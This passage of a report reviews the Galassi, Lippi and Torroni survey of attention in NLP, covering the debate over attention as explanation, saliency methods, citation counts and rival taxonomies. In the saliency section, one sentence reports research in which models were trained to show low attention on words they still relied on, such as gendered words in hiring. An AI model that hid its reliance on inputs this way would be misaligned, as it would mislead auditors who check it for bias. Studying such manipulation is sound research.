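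Even with that correction, using entropy as a measure of confidence needs testing. The news classifier above did well with uniform weights, which have the maximum entropy. That maximum rises with the length of the text, from 2 bits for four words to almost 11 bits for a hospital record of 1,858 tokens, the average in the diabetes dataset. Anyone using the measure would therefore have to correct for length.

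### Saliency methods and a mathematical analysis

Bastings and Filippova (2020) pointed out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that researchers who want to know which words mattered to a prediction already have an alternative to attention in saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. Some multiply each word's vector by the gradient of the output. Others pass the output's relevance back through the network layer by layer, or erase words and measure the effect. These methods generally follow the computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the words' representations may already have mixed. Gradients take only one extra backward pass, so convenience is a weak reason to use attention instead.

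Their argument is strongest for model developers, who need faithful explanations to find faults. They accept that attention may suit other users, and mention a study in which supervised attention helped people finish a task faster. They also report that Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put less weight on certain words while still relying on those words for predictions. This result is more damaging to the case for attention as an explanation than the 2019 experiments. Low attention weights on gendered words, for example, would not prove that a hiring model ignores them.

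Saliency methods have three problems of their own, which Bastings and Filippova conceded. Erasing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. Some methods are also unreliable, and scores for single words can't show how the words work together.

They also questioned whether the debate had focused on the right task. They cited work by Vashishth and colleagues showing that uniform weights substantially damage a translation model, while random weights barely affect text classification. Attention could therefore be more informative in translation, where researchers first inspected the weights. But even in translation, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched source and target words better than attention did.

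*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the papers that followed and also concluded that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) summarises one of the review's examples: attention in the language model BERT can provide reliable explanations for tasks involving grammar. This is useful for learning what an attention head usually does, but it doesn't show that the same head explains a particular output, since other parts of the model may have determined it.

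Lopardo and colleagues then worked out mathematically what attention weights leave out. They studied a Transformer-like classifier with a single attention layer, in which the final layer applies a vector u to the context vector c. For one head, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector of word t is:

aₜWᵥᵀu + (aₜ / √nₖ) · (u · (vₜ − c)) · Wₖᵀq

Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce the values and keys. The first term is the effect of changing the word's value, and the second is the effect of changing its key, which shifts the attention weights. Both terms contain the attention weight aₜ, so weights and gradients are correlated to some extent. But both also contain u, so the gradient also depends on what the model does after the attention step.

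To see the difference, suppose three words have the weights from the worked example, and the final layer turns their values into 0, −2 and 1.

| Word | Attention weight | Score from final layer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.245 | −2 | −0.49 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

The output is −0.40, so the classifier labels the text negative. The first word has the largest attention weight but adds nothing to the total. Of the other two words, one raises the total and the other lowers it, which the weights can't show because they are never negative. Deleting the first word would increase the remaining weights and change the output to about −1.19, but the label would stay the same.

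Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar result for LIME, a method that hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. For long texts, a word's LIME score depends roughly on its contribution minus that of the blank token that replaces it. They concluded that gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights alone. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, where the relationship between weights and gradients may not hold. It is still strong evidence that the weights aren't a complete explanation, because they leave out part of the computation even in such a simple model.

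They also describe work by Neely and colleagues that weakens part of the original case against attention. Neely and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree, especially in complex settings, and argued that agreement is a poor test when nobody knows the right answer. If so, a low τ between attention and gradients means that at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which. The experiments that removed or replaced weights don't have this problem, because they measured the effect on the model's output.

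### Attention weights in large language models

In large language models, the first token often serves as an "attention sink", taking up surplus weight whatever its content, as in the ungated model of Qiu and colleagues. This problem hardly arose in the debate over BiLSTM classifiers. A chart of that model's weights would make the first token look like the most important one in almost any text. Like the first word in the table above, however, it may have a high weight but a value that adds little to the output. Because of sinks, the weights cannot be read literally as measures of importance, although the differences among the remaining tokens may still be informative.

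Gates create a related problem. If a head's gate is close to zero, even a token with a weight of 0.9 has almost no influence through that head. Anyone inspecting such a model would at least have to multiply the weights by the gate.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word after being instructed not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on "Do not" was 0.006 whether the model failed or succeeded. The average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal and warns against treating them as a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

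*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller study with 36 matched cases, compares five kinds of message inserted while a model was malfunctioning. The kind that attracted the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect ranked third in attention. Messages with more surprising wording seemed to attract more attention.

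Both results are evidence against using average attention to predict behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about individual heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* averages over heads and reports means across layers, and the smaller study averages over the heads of one layer. If a few heads determined whether the model obeyed, averaging could hide their effect. To find them, researchers would need to change particular heads and measure the output, much as Serrano and Smith did with single weights.

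In some recent models, most layers have no explicit attention weights to inspect. About three-quarters of Kimi K3's layers are linear, and a chart of its attention would have to leave them out. The token representations that reach the other layers may already contain information that the linear layers brought in from elsewhere in the text.

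## How widely the survey is cited, and for what

"Attention in Natural Language Processing" had 615 citations in Scopus and 481 in Web of Science, two commercial databases of academic literature, according to the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia's repository in September 2026. OpenAlex, a free database, had counted 618 in April 2026.

The counts differ mainly because the databases index different publications. Web of Science selects journals and conferences more strictly than Scopus. OpenAlex includes more preprints and repository copies, but it can miss citations when it has no machine-readable reference list for a paper. Google Scholar also includes theses and documents on university websites, so it usually gives the highest counts. *CV Galassi*, a curriculum vitae from 2025, lists 1,700 Google Scholar citations for all of Galassi's publications, against 967 in Scopus. If the same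 ratio held for the survey alone, its 615 Scopus citations would correspond to roughly 1,080 in Google Scholar. This estimate is rough because the ratio varies between papers.

Duplicate records can also distort the counts. Modena's repository has a second entry for the preprint, *Attention, please!* (Galassi, Lippi and Torroni, 2019), which shows no Scopus citations and wrongly lists the preprint as published in the journal in 2019. A database that keeps two such records may split the citations between them, giving each a lower count than a merged record would have.

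### Citations over time

OpenAlex's count breaks down by year as follows:

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 4 | 17 | 61 | 110 | 154 | 150 | 106 | 16 |

Citations peaked in 2023 and 2024, then fell by 29% in 2025. Databases often add papers months after publication, which may explain part of the fall, so the 2025 figure could still rise.

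Scopus counts provide a rough check on the apparent slowdown in citations. Modena's page for the survey showed 595 Scopus citations in May 2026, a rise of 20 in about four months, or five a month. OpenAlex's figures work out at about nine a month for 2025 and 13 a month for 2023. Late indexing matters less here, since a paper that Scopus adds late still raises the total when it is added. But the repositories don't seem to update their figures promptly. In June, the University of Bologna's page showed 589, fewer than Modena's had shown a month earlier, so the four-month interval could be off by some weeks. The slowdown is still probably real, which would not be surprising for a survey whose newest sources are from 2019.

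OpenAlex also gives the survey a field-weighted score of about 47, which means it has about 47 times the average number of citations for works of the same type, field and year. It ranks in the top 1% of comparable works. The score sounds more dramatic than the ranking because most papers get few citations, which keeps the average low. Surveys also tend to get more citations than papers on a single experiment, since authors can cite one survey instead of dozens of original papers.

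A more useful comparison is with a similar survey, *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, which had 491 Scopus citations in March 2026, less than three years after its journal issue of April 2023. That is about 14 citations a month since the issue date, compared with about 11 for the survey by Galassi and colleagues up to May 2026. Both surveys were available before they appeared in print, so the monthly rates are approximate, but the later survey seems to be catching up.

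### What citing works take from it

A citation count doesn't show what the survey was used for. The three citing works below come from different fields and years, but they are not a random sample and are too few to estimate how common each kind of use is.

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, a 2020 review, cites the survey only for the statement that NLP is among the most common application areas for attention. Its explanation of how attention works in translation relies on the RNNsearch paper instead.

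*Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* (2026) is just as brief. It cites the survey, along with two other works, for the success of multi-head attention in "diverse domains". This is a missed opportunity, because the paper proposes a new way of computing energy scores, which is exactly what the taxonomy was meant to classify. A network reads the input X and produces a grid of matrices Mᵢⱼ, one for each pair of heads i and j. The energy scores for head i are:

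Sᵢ = X (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ(X)) Xᵀ / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the size of each head. In the survey's terms, this is a bilinear compatibility function whose matrix depends on the input, whereas an ordinary bilinear function keeps the same matrix after training. The paper presents the matrices for pairs of different heads as a way to model interactions between heads, but only their sum enters the formula, so a network that produced one matrix per head directly could give the same scores.

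The 2021 text of *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2019) refers readers to Galassi and colleagues' survey for the different distribution functions, a dimension that its own taxonomy lacks. It also cites their survey as a general reference for attention in NLP.

None of these citations concerns the survey's discussion of attention as explanation.

The survey's vocabulary may have spread further than its taxonomy. *Pixels to Prose* (2024), a review of image-captioning systems, describes attention with a function f, energy scores e and a distribution function g. These terms and letters match the survey's, but are applied to regions of an image instead of words. They could have come from the survey or from another work that had adopted them. *Pixels to Prose* also gets one detail backwards by describing the score as the importance of queries in relation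 to keys.

Galassi, Lippi and Torroni use attention to varying degrees in their later work. In 2023 they published a network for argument mining, which means finding arguments in a text and working out how they relate. Galassi says the network combines attention with residual networks, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, and in the same sentence mentions the survey as an earlier step in the same line of research. The survey plausibly informed the design, although designing a single attention module requires only a small part of the taxonomy.

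The connection is weaker for the papers on unfair clauses in consumer contracts. Galassi describes this work as a way to reuse English contracts that people have already labelled. The method matches their clauses to clauses with similar content in another language and copies the labels across. It addresses a shortage of training data, and Galassi mentions neither attention nor the survey when describing it.

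### Rival surveys

At least three other groups published general taxonomies of attention within a few years: Chaudhari and colleagues; de Santana Correia and Colombini (2021), in *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*; and Gianni Brauwers and Flavius Frasincar, in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. De Santana Correia and Colombini also wrote a second survey, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*.

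The table compares how the four taxonomies divide up the field, with RNNsearch as an example.

| Survey | Coverage | Main divisions | RNNsearch in its terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galassi and colleagues | NLP | Input representation, compatibility function, distribution function, multiplicity | Keys in context, additive, softmax, one input |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Several domains | Number of sequences, abstraction levels, positions, representations | Distinctive, single-level, soft |
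| de Santana Correia and Colombini | Several domains | Components, function of the process, nature of the stimulus, nature of the process, continuity | Divided, oriented |
| Brauwers and Frasincar | Several domains | Related to features, related to queries, general | Singular features, additive score, softmax alignment |

Chaudhari and colleagues call RNNsearch "distinctive" because its query and keys come from two different sequences, and "soft" because every source word gets some weight. Their categories don't depend on how the model computes energy scores, so replacing RNNsearch's small scoring network with a dot product would change its classification in Galassi and colleagues' taxonomy but not in Chaudhari and colleagues'.

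Their account of the general model goes further back, however. They compare attention with a regression method that Nadaraya and Watson proposed separately in 1964, which predicts an outcome for a new case x from known cases xᵢ and their outcomes yᵢ:

ŷ = Σ α(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

The new case is the query, the known cases are the keys, and their outcomes are the values. The method's weighting function α is fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns it.

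De Santana Correia and Colombini took their categories from psychology and neuroscience. They selected 51 main models from more than 650 papers and compared them by criteria such as whether attention is "selective" or "divided", and whether it can shift between targets over time ("oriented") or stays on one ("sustained"). These terms make it easier to compare networks with theories of human attention, but they describe the calculation less precisely. They define selective attention as giving equal weight to whatever it selects and none to the rest, and divided attention as giving some weight to everything. Sparsemax can produce weights of 0.854, 0.146 and 0, which fit neither definition. DeepSeek-V3.2 also fits neither, because it ignores most tokens and weights the selected ones unequally.

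Brauwers and Frasincar take the approach closest to that of Galassi and colleagues. Their general model has the same steps, and they also call their main categories orthogonal. But they put queries in a separate category, whereas Galassi and colleagues discuss them mostly under input representation and multiplicity.

The rival surveys also added to the confusion over names that Galassi and colleagues had tried to clear up. Chaudhari and colleagues use "alignment function" for the compatibility function, while Brauwers and Frasincar use it for the distribution function. A reader who moves between the two surveys could easily mistake a scoring function for softmax, a problem that Galassi and colleagues' terms avoid.

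The later surveys criticised earlier ones mainly for being narrow. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the survey by Galassi and colleagues as specific to one domain, which is true of its examples. But its general model needs only a set of vectors, and Brauwers and Frasincar themselves point out that attention doesn't depend on how the vectors are organised, so the model also works for images or sound. Chaudhari and colleagues also present their taxonomy and discussion of interpretability as additions to what the domain-specific surveys offered, but Galassi and colleagues' survey also has a taxonomy and discusses interpretability.

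Brauwers and Frasincar complain more broadly that previous taxonomies lacked the depth and structure to distinguish attention mechanisms properly. This seems too harsh on the survey by Galassi and colleagues, which separates scoring from normalising and lists several functions for each. It is a fairer criticism of the taxonomy by Chaudhari and colleagues, which leaves out scoring functions.

### The claim to be first

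In the published abstract, Galassi and colleagues describe their article as "the first extensive categorization" of the literature on attention in NLP. In the abstract of their 2019 preprint, they promised a unified model and a discussion of "the dimensions along which proposals differ", but did not make that claim or use the word "taxonomy".

Judging by preprint dates, Galassi and colleagues were the first of these four groups. They posted theirs in February 2019, and Chaudhari and colleagues followed in April. Brauwers and Frasincar submitted their manuscript in July 2020, and both surveys by de Santana Correia and Colombini date from 2021. But Chaudhari and colleagues' survey had been public for more than two years by the time Galassi and colleagues' article appeared in the journal.

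The claim is also limited to NLP. Galassi and colleagues were not the first to survey attention in general, since Chaudhari and colleagues list a 2016 survey of attention in computer vision by Wang and Tax. Within NLP, the claim depends heavily on the word "extensive", because a shorter or less systematic overview would not contradict it. With that qualification the claim is defensible, but the survey preceded a broader one by only two months.
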